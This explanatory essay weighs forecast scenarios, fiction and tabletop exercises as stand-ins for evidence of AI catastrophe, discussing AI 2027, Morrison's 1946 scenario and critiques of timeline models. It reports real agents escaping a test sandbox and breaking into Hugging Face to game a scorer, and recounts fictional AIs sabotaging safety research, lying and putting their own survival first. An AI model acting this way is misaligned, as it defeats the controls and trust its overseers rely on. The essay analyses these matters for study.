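# Narrative scenarios and fiction as substitutes for evidence of AI catastrophe

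## What evidence of AI catastrophe is missing, and what stories are used for

People who warn of an AI catastrophe mean an event in which AI systems kill on the scale of a war, permanently take control from human institutions, or wipe out humanity. No such event has happened, so there is no equivalent of Hiroshima, with a ruined city that doubters could visit and a casualty list that both sides accept. Researchers, campaigners and film-makers who think such an event is possible therefore often describe it in a story, such as a forecast with specific dates, a role-played crisis, a film or a fable.

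Using invented disasters to illustrate the dangers of a technology is older than the present worry about AI. In 1946, physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb described an imagined disaster set in New York. Critics object that an invented disaster shows only what its author can imagine. Defenders answer that writing a disaster out step by step exposes mistakes that stay hidden in abstract argument.

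### The evidence in December 2026

There is a good deal of evidence short of a catastrophe. Models keep getting more capable. OpenAI (2026) points to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models such as its own GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, many-step cyberattacks. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read the reasoning that models wrote out during its tests and found them cheating in ways they recognised their users would not want. METR has since documented dozens of real incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and one of these incidents made headlines.

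In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had relaxed some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to seal them off from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) traded tips on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so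 that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the effort did not improve their scores.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". There is strong evidence that agents worked around technical controls, pooled their discoveries and broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the message-board activity in late May, weeks before the people in charge of security understood what it meant. But nobody died, the agents took a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them. The agents were pursuing a test score, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The inquiry did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so it does not establish how much difference better safeguards would have made. Predicting a catastrophe from the break-in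 also requires a forecast of how capable later models will be and a claim about what will or won't stop them.

Experts disagree about those additions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two camps differed over forecasts and causes, but rarely over present facts. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology but disagree on how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun holds that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy holds that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but not from extinction. The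 Hugging Face break-in, a cybersecurity failure that people did recover from, is consistent with both views. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but the pattern would explain why new incidents do so little to resolve the disagreement, and why people turn to stories, whose plots consist mostly of a forecast and a chain of causes.

### The forms of story

A *forecast scenario* describes the future in dated steps and is offered as a prediction or as one likely course of events. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a prominent example. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, distinguishes scenarios that follow a single path from sets that branch. In a *tabletop exercise*, people play governments, companies or other actors and respond in turns to an imagined crisis, so the ending depends on the players as well as on whoever wrote the opening. A *fiction film*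 such as *The Terminator* is made to entertain and doesn't claim to be accurate. A *documentary* shows real people, and viewers can check whether they hold the views they express, but it can present a future disaster only through talk and illustration. A *parable* is a short invented story that stands in for an argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use parables throughout their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

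Events can prove a forecast scenario wrong, but a parable fails only if its comparison is a bad one.

### Three jobs of a story

Much of the quarrel over such stories comes from running together three jobs:

1. Making a harm understandable. The reader comes away able to say what would happen, to whom, and by what steps.
2. Making a harm seem likelier. The reader's estimate of the chance goes up, whether or not it should.
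3. Giving a reason to believe in the harm. The reader gets something that ought to move the estimate, such as an observation or a sound argument.

In probability theory, an observation $E$ supports a claim $H$ to the extent that $E$ is more probable if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false. The ratio $P(E \mid H) / P(E \mid \text{not } H)$ measures this support, and a ratio of 1 means no support. A novelist could write the same story of machine takeover whether or not a takeover was coming, so even a frightening novel has a ratio of about 1. The ratio is very large for the Hugging Face break-in and the claim "AI agents can escape their controls and attack outsiders". For the break-in and the claim "AI will destroy humanity", the ratio depends on the forecasts and causes that LeCun and Yampolskiy dispute.

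A story can raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, give reasons for that estimate, or help them picture the harm, and it can do one of these without the others. A film can raise a viewer's estimate merely because its scenes come to mind easily. A technical report can give excellent reasons without helping readers picture the harm. Understanding a scenario can even lower the estimate, when a reader sees all the steps and decides that one of them wouldn't happen.

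Readers also cannot tell from the feel of a text whether it records real events. A reporter for Fortune (2026) thought of a printout of the 23-page report on the Hugging Face break-in as a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel", although the events in it were real. Geographical Imaginations' *Nuclear narcissism* describes a *Collier's* magazine article of August 1950 that presented an imagined atomic attack on Manhattan as a report. Its author drew on military surveys and official interviews, and told readers at the end that the account was fiction.

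### The case against fictional evidence

The main objection to using stories as evidence is that it means drawing conclusions about the world from things a writer made up and picked out for a story. Yudkowsky named this error, and *Generalization from fictional evidence*, a short entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. He set out the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He started from the observation that when he brought up advanced AI, his listeners brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

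One problem is that plots have to entertain. Yudkowsky borrows a question from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That outcome may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. Yudkowsky argues that correcting for drama would not be enough, because a story cannot express probabilities. A novelist has to choose specific details even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

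One short name then covers all those invented details, as if they were a single idea. Yudkowsky uses rough numbers to show what this hides. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Suppose it takes 100 bits to single out a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, from $2^{100}$ possibilities, or about $10^{30}$. Ninety-eight bits would leave four, and it would then be reasonable to ask "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" Someone who starts with that question has skipped nearly all the work of narrowing the possibilities. The question also steers discussion towards who would win a war between humans and machines and away from, say, how many kinds of artificial mind are possible.

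People can treat a film as evidence without believing it. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet people respond to a question about AI by asking whether it didn't lead to nuclear war, as though the films had recorded events on another planet. Yudkowsky caught himself doing it too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would not add much intelligence, he retorted that the character had lost most of his hardware, even though both the character and the hardware were fictional.

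He does allow that fiction can be some evidence. Vinge's choice to write the character that way might reflect what Vinge expected, and it deserves as much weight as Vinge's opinion does. By the same reasoning, a forecast scenario is some evidence when its authors have a good record and say they believe it, but the scenes and dialogue add nothing to the evidence of their judgement. The argument applies equally to a reader who fears machines because of Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, and to one who relaxes because the humans win.

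### What writing a scenario can add

The best reply concedes that a scenario adds no observation, but points out that writing one can expose flaws in the writer's thinking. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, recommends testing policy proposals this way. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that a concrete sequence of events invites "what if?" questions that a general proposal does not. What if alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, turns out much harder than expected? What if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? Such questions can show that a plan works only under optimistic assumptions. The group found an inconsistency in its own thinking while writing a later scenario, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that outdoes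 the best human programmers.

Writing a scenario can teach people something without new data, because they do not see everything that follows from what they already believe. A mathematician can likewise learn from a proof without running an experiment. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that filling in the whole picture sometimes made them judge a possibility more likely and sometimes less. Writing a scenario also answers Yudkowsky's deepest complaint, that borrowed fictions stop people from using their own imagination, because the author has to do the imagining.

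Writing a scenario, however, mostly benefits the writer. Readers don't see the discarded drafts and awkward questions, so the finished story looks to them much like any other unless the writer also publishes the assumptions behind it. Internal consistency is also a weak test, because two consistent scenarios can reach opposite outcomes.

### Philip Morrison's New York

People still needed invented disasters after a real one happened in August 1945. About a hundred days after Hiroshima, *Life* magazine published "The 36-Hour War", in which atomic bombs explode over New York, Chicago and other American targets within seconds and kill ten million people. Censorship was one reason for such stories. Geographical Imaginations recounts that the American occupation authorities in Japan suppressed photographs of the dead and injured, so readers in the United States mostly saw mushroom clouds and aerial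 views of flattened ground.

The physicist Philip Morrison gave another reason for telling a story when he wrote that even pictures of the damage at Hiroshima left the reader's grasp of it "abstract and remote". He had helped to assemble the bomb on Tinian and later walked through the ruins with an army mission. His essay opened *One World or None*, a 1946 book by leading scientists for the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic energy. In it he imagined the bomb exploding half a mile above Third Avenue and East 20th Street in Manhattan. Old men lie charred on the side that faced the flash, brownstones topple into the streets, and at least 300,000 people die. Time's *World War III Preview*, a review from the week of publication, repeated the death toll and called the book a "calm, hair-raising warning".

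Morrison invented little in his scenario beyond its location. The record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), where he testified that December, shows how much evidence he had from Hiroshima. More than 260 of the city's 300 registered doctors could not help the injured, and 26 of its 33 modern fire stations were useless. The blast destroyed houses for a mile in every direction and did heavy damage for three or four. When a senator asked whether the massive buildings of lower Manhattan would confine the blast, Morrison answered from physics that the wave loses energy as it knocks structures down, so the damage might reach somewhat less far in a denser city. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's official study of the bombing, also estimated the effects on American cities, but acknowledged that these estimates had "a different sort of validity" from its measurements.

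A writer on AI catastrophe has no such survey to work from. Morrison knew what the weapon was, that it worked, and what it had done to a city of about 300,000 people, and he changed one variable. The AI writer has to imagine a system more capable than any that now exists, a reason for it to do harm, a way for it to get past the people trying to stop it, and the harm itself. The Hugging Face break-in provides a little evidence about getting past controls. The rest is inference, and vivid prose does not help the reader judge whether that inference is sound.

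Even the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not guarantee persuasion either. Melillo (2023) reports in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* that in October 1945 only 17 percent of Americans wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs. From late summer 1946, the scientists tried to change that with radio spots, including one that told listeners they were sitting on a keg of dynamite. The campaign failed, and Melillo blames a shortage of money, quarrels among the scientists, and messages that frightened people without telling them what they could do. This is a journalist's judgement on one campaign with no comparison group, and Soviet-American hostility might have prevented international control regardless of the campaign.

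*One World or None* sold 100,000 copies. Six decades later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) judged Morrison's chapter more relevant in an age of terrorism than it had been during the Cold War, and found the physics in the book still sound. The book's political predictions were less accurate. Harold Urey, a chemist, rightly foresaw the fear and secrecy that the bomb would bring, but none of the contributors foresaw a world divided between two superpowers, although the first signs were already there when they wrote.

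## Writing a dated forecast: how AI 2027 was made

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors had no past AI catastrophe to model *AI 2027* on, so they started from measured trends and worked forward. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published the scenario on 3 April 2025 as its first major release.

Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean is a Harvard student who forecasts chip production. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite their draft in a livelier style.

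### An earlier attempt

Kokotajlo had done this before, with less effort. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting models that reason in written steps, gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

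They also admit that it got many things wrong, without listing them. For example, the story has AIs first playing the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human players in online games in 2022. The four successes were picked out afterwards, so they are hard to weigh without knowing how many predictions the post made and how surprising each was in 2021.

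Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than the older post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, judged as of April 2028. He pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins, so the bet is worth taking only if he is at least 89% sure of winning.

### From trend lines to a finished draft

The part of AI 2027 that covers 2025 and 2026 is mostly extrapolation. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and scores on standard tests. GPT-4, for example, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train. In the story, the leading company has trained a model with $10^{27}$ by late 2025 and is building data centres that could train one with $10^{28}$.

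In the scenario, AI systems speed up AI research from 2027 onwards, which makes the trends steeper and much harder to predict. During that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Working forwards partly guards against choosing a disaster first and inventing the steps that lead to it, but people who already expect a disaster may keep judging that the most likely next step leads towards one.

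The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to predict things that trend lines are little help with, such as how a president will react to a stolen AI model. (The project's own counts range from "more than a dozen" to over 30, perhaps because they were made at different times.) The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story's calendar, which the team describes as the last period that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The plot after that point, including both endings, therefore rests much more on judgement than the opening does.

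More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. Those who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI. The team sought criticism, but the critics weren't necessarily satisfied, and some of them saw only parts of the text.

Alexander then rewrote the content. The team says that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". His rewrite made the scenario readable, but readers of the main text can't easily tell researched details from decorative ones. The footnotes help. In one, the team explains that the contract through which the Pentagon hires the leading company is not necessarily the most likely arrangement, and that they picked it to be concrete.

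The team wrote the catastrophic ending first, by asking what would happen next. It then went back to the middle of the story and wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. For this branch, unlike the first, the team chose the kind of ending before writing the events that led to it.

### What happens in the story

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It builds a series of models and uses each one to speed up the research that produces the next. By early 2026, Agent-1 is helping OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, so it pools its researchers and sends most of its new chips to one giant site. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, a later OpenBrain model.

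A month later OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, Agent-3, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has Agent-4, a *superhuman AI researcher*. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. With 300,000 copies running, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it, so it wants to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and treats its rules as an annoyance. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An older model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

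In the *race* ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins over officials with excellent advice and takes charge of a vast military and industrial build-up. Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with China's AI, which is also disloyal to its makers, and both countries hand control to a joint successor they believe will keep the peace. Poverty ends and most diseases have cures. In mid-2030 the successor decides people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

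In the *slowdown* ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, brings in outside researchers, and catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down, builds models that reason in readable English, and builds on these to develop a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Meanwhile, the President merges rival American projects into OpenBrain to protect its lead. The American AI makes a deal with China's AI, which is disloyal to China, by offering it a share of the resources in space.

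Although this is the hopeful version, the AI Futures Project's *Summary* puts it under the heading of a committee takeover. Humanity prospers because a small group with total control happens to use it fairly well.

### Why the authors wanted dates and numbers

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They call the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go, but think it is worth attempting for the same reason that the US military games out a war over Taiwan. Vague claims about the future frustrated them. When a claim is specific, other people can say where they disagree, and everyone can check later who was right.

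To encourage disagreement, the project offered $100 for any error found, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the story, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. It also offered to bet, and Diego Basch took an even-money $100 bet that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo and colleagues found that most of the proposed bets depended on whether AI research would suddenly accelerate in 2027 or 2028. When most of a story's specific claims depend on one event, they will be right or wrong together, so hundreds of claims provide far fewer separate chances to prove the story wrong than they appear to.

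The team wanted AI 2027 to be accurate, but also hoped it would start a conversation about how to steer towards good outcomes. When a blog reader asked who the scenario was for, the AI Futures Project replied that its first priority was being correct, its second was explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, and reaching powerful groups was "maybe third". Another reader was baffled that people who expected the world to change within a few years would choose this order, and suggested a political action committee. Kokotajlo answered that some critics accused him of panicking and others of not panicking enough. He said his skill was prediction and that other people would be better at advocacy.

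### The model behind the dates

Five research supplements accompany the story, covering when AI will automate coding, how fast progress goes after that, computing power, the goals AIs might develop, and security against theft. The first, the timelines forecast, drew the heaviest criticism. It used two methods, the simpler of which built on METR's measurements of *time horizons*. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

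The method starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. Lifland chose 10 years as the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. They then estimated how quickly the horizon doubles, worked out when it would reach the threshold, added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total to account for AI speeding up the research. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a spread of dates.

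Much depends on whether the doublings themselves get quicker. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a steady doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

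$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

However large $n$ gets, this total never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$. With the forecast's central values, $T_0 = 4.5$ months and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point.

The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's threshold, counting 10 years as 20,000 working hours and leaving out the adjustments for cost and for faster research.

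| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Assuming that the AI of 2025 was sixty billion times worse adds more than 13 years to the forecast on the steady curve and about eight months on the accelerating one. Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, tried the 15-nanosecond start in the project's own simulation. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and he joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become a superhuman AI within a few years. But the median moved out to 2035, so the full simulation, which also includes the steady curve, was more sensitive to its starting point than the accelerating curve alone.

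The team conceded that it had built the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clear how heavily the trend influenced the results. It defended the trend as a description of recent AI progress that should not be extended to abilities as limited as a sloth's. It also said the other method, which estimates how long AI will take to go from scoring well on tests to doing real work, was less affected and had informed its views more.

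That is a fair answer about the sloth, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time. The original model included no uncertainty in this figure, and the arguments for an accelerating curve were weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that a person needs less extra skill to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. That may be true of people, but titotal doubted that it applies to language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long tasks.

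A graph the team had used to publicise the forecast also showed a different curve from the one in the code. Lifland's revision of June 2025 treated the 10% as uncertain. In their longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters still rejected most of the criticisms, but they paid titotal $500 for finding bugs and mistakes. They explained that they had published the model partly so that others could see where their estimates came from and criticise them.

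By August 2026 the forecasters had come to agree with the critics in part. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue, and all three gave similar dates.

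The story depends less on the model than many readers assume. The team built the time-horizon version late, as a simpler alternative to its main method, and did not derive the plot from either simulation. The dates in the story are the team's judgement, which it tries to justify in the supplements. An error in the code therefore does not refute the story, and the charts support it less than they appear to.

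### Objections to the plot

Other critics accepted the dates for the sake of argument and questioned the events. Max Harms, who liked the scenario overall, thought it too quick to assume a single leading American company when several might be closely matched. The team replied that most industries have a leader, even if only by a few months, and that once AI research speeds up enough, a few months' lead becomes a huge gap in ability. This reply depends on research speeding up as fast as it does in the story. If it doesn't, Harms's picture of a close race is better, and no company has a large enough lead to slow down for safety.

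Harms also doubted that China would clearly fall behind, as did the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained. The scenario's case that it would rests mainly on chips. In August 2027 China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. Brilliant researchers had previously made up for a shortage of chips, but by this stage in the story AIs are doing the research in both countries, so the side that can run more of them wins. The argument is coherent, but it applies only once human researchers hardly matter, and it gives little reason to expect either side to be ahead when that period starts. The team promised a separate post on the question.

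A reader, Wei Dai, pointed out a plot hole in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting its disloyalty and helps run the company's network security, so it should see that the humans are closing in, yet it lets them cut its shared memory without a fight. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before but left the story as it was. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before it finds out. He also said that trying to break out earlier would have been very risky. If Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, he added, the result would be roughly what the race ending depicts, so the objection counts only against the slowdown ending.

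His last point implies that the ending depends on more than the committee's vote. The slowdown ending also requires an AI that can't talk or fight its way out, and the story leaves open whether Agent-4 could. If Agent-4 were more cunning, the committee might vote for caution and still end up in the other branch.

Steve Newman criticized the scenario's speed. The takeoff supplement estimates that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at an ordinary human pace, and the story fits this into about a year. Newman cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that if a fraction $b$ of the work can't be sped up, the whole can't speed up by more than a factor of $1/b$. If 1 per cent of the work can't be sped up, the maximum speedup is 100, but the scenario needs about 250.

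Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply the team endorsed, answered that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the job, so no human task would slow the research. The remaining constraint is computing power for experiments. Greenblatt thought much better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same chips more than 100 times as useful, but acknowledged that this looks aggressive as an extrapolation from the differences between human researchers. The disagreement is therefore about how much better than the best human an AI could be at choosing experiments, which nobody has measured.

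Anton Leicht objected that companies will have to sell their best models widely to keep attracting investment, which would use up chips and provoke a backlash. Both would slow research. The team answered that private demonstrations would keep investors happy for the single year that mattered, and pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion without having made a product.

### From forecast to plan: AI 2040

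When the project tests a policy by writing a scenario, it also treats it as a flaw if the policy works only when some major actor behaves against its own incentives. A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The project replied that a policy may rely on irrational behaviour if its author argues that the behaviour is likely. Another reader wanted scenarios to specify who has the authority to order a pause and who could overrule them. A story can easily omit these details by saying only that "the government" acts.

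In July 2026 the team published a whole scenario built around a policy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they act and delay it until 2040. Alexander, who wrote a little of the text but is not a listed co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when that benefits it.

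The plot depends on a treaty that has to work even if the two countries don't trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of the chips, and assumes that China hides the rest and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that this secret project would need more than ten years to become decisive. The treaty also might not last, and better technology will eventually make dangerous AI possible on a few easily hidden machines, so the plan has to finish within a decade or two. The countries let AI advance to the level of the best human minds by the mid-2030s, then stop and use those AIs, under guard, to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

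Writing a policy as a story can turn "slow down" into a schedule with reasons behind it, because the writer has to say what happens to the hidden chips. Some choices had other reasons, however. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs of the time advised waiting until 2100, people should wait. He also says that the team moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington.

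On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, Kokotajlo acknowledged that the scenario assumes the government does what its authors recommend. This is no flaw in a plan, since all advice assumes that somebody takes it. But the story is therefore not evidence that the plan will happen, and a government that ignored the plan would not prove it wrong. Critics have to challenge the predicted results of following the plan, as one commenter on the announcement did. He argued that controlling chips won't help if researchers remain free to publish a method so efficient that ordinary hardware is enough. Kokotajlo replied that the plan is already meant to slow such discoveries, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

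*Superintelligence soon*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, proposed that one plainly absurd key premise should discredit a whole scenario, just as jurors may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lies about one material fact. The rule makes sense for an ending that depends on every earlier step, but it is too harsh for a plan with separable parts. Inspectors could count chips, for example, whether or not AI ever cures cancer.

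### A checklist for judging a forecast scenario

1. Is the story a prediction or a recommendation, and which assumptions does its ending need? Change them one at a time. If the ending survives almost any change, as the accelerating curve survived a 15-nanosecond start, the assumptions may not be doing the work that the author thinks they are.
2. Which claims could turn out false by a known date? AI 2027 put the AI agents of mid-2025 at 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and anyone can look that up. Nobody can score its remark that public debate in July 2027 is "confused and chaotic". Count separately the claims that don't depend on the same event.
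3. Where does each important number come from? It may be a measurement, an extended trend, an expert's guess or a detail chosen for colour, and a careful author labels which. If there is a model, check that the charts match the code and ask whether it came before or after the story.
4. What makes the alternative endings differ? Look for extra assumptions hidden behind the official turning point, such as an AI that is cunning in one branch and passive in the other. Look too for a rival scenario by someone who disagrees, because a team's second ending usually shares the premises of its first.

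## Running a scenario exercise

*AI 2027* gives readers two prewritten endings, while players in a tabletop exercise create their own within limits the organiser sets. People still play versions of the game that the AI Futures Project used while drafting the story.

### The AI Futures exercise, step by step

About a dozen people take part in a scenario exercise. Omega Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from a community space in Montréal, gives the roles as the US government, a leading AI company's management and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Players are supposed to do what their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Adler played the AI, one man represented the whole AI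 safety community, and other players took the roles of the US President and his chief of staff.

The facilitator then describes the starting situation. In the Montréal version it is January 2028, and an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. The players do not decide how fast AI improves from there. In Adler's session it improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

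Dice determine the AI's goals. The possibilities include goals its makers would be happy with, goals they wouldn't, and mixtures of the two. Adler rolled a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by people if it had to choose.

Play then proceeds in turns of about 30 minutes, each standing for one to three months. Players bargain, make plans and act. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides what happens when players' actions conflict, rolling dice if the result is truly uncertain. For example, if the China player tries to steal a model, the facilitator might give the theft a one-in-three chance of success and roll a die. Although the roll is impartial, the odds are the facilitator's opinion, and a session contains many such opinions, most of them formed in a few seconds. One player wished for more faithful responses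 to inventive strategies, because the facilitator only had time to improvise quick rulings on them.

A session lasts three to four hours, though some have run past six. Afterwards players compare what they did with what they might have done. After one game, for instance, Kokotajlo thought the China player could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier.

### Two other designs

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, runs a shorter and more tightly scripted exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the version about rogue AI agents. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting, which takes two hours and needs no preparation.

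In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and agree on what to recommend. The second turn is set a week later. Uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be responsible, and they have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. After the players respond, the facilitator asks them to judge their own first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

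RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players do in the first can prevent it. The facilitator therefore has few outcomes to decide, and different groups face nearly the same problem, which makes their answers easier to compare. But the exercise can't show where the players' choices would have led. RAND's format suits an organiser who wants to know what officials would ask for in a crisis, and the AI Futures Project's suits one who wants to explore how events might unfold.

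*Intelligence Rising* is closer to the AI Futures game. Its players represent countries such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all competing to develop AI. According to its project page at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the designers wanted decision-makers to test their assumptions. They have made five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

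### Exercises with officials and legislators

Governments have taken part in several exercises since 2025. RAND's sessions on rogue agents began that spring, and the players included serving officials and former deputy secretaries. Also that spring, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports that people from government, universities and business attended.

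*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the story, criminals use FlowGPT, an AI model the government has backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the developer, ministers have to admit their own mistake and damage a national champion. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appears with few safeguards and is free for anyone to download, which makes any leverage the ministers had over the first developer useless.

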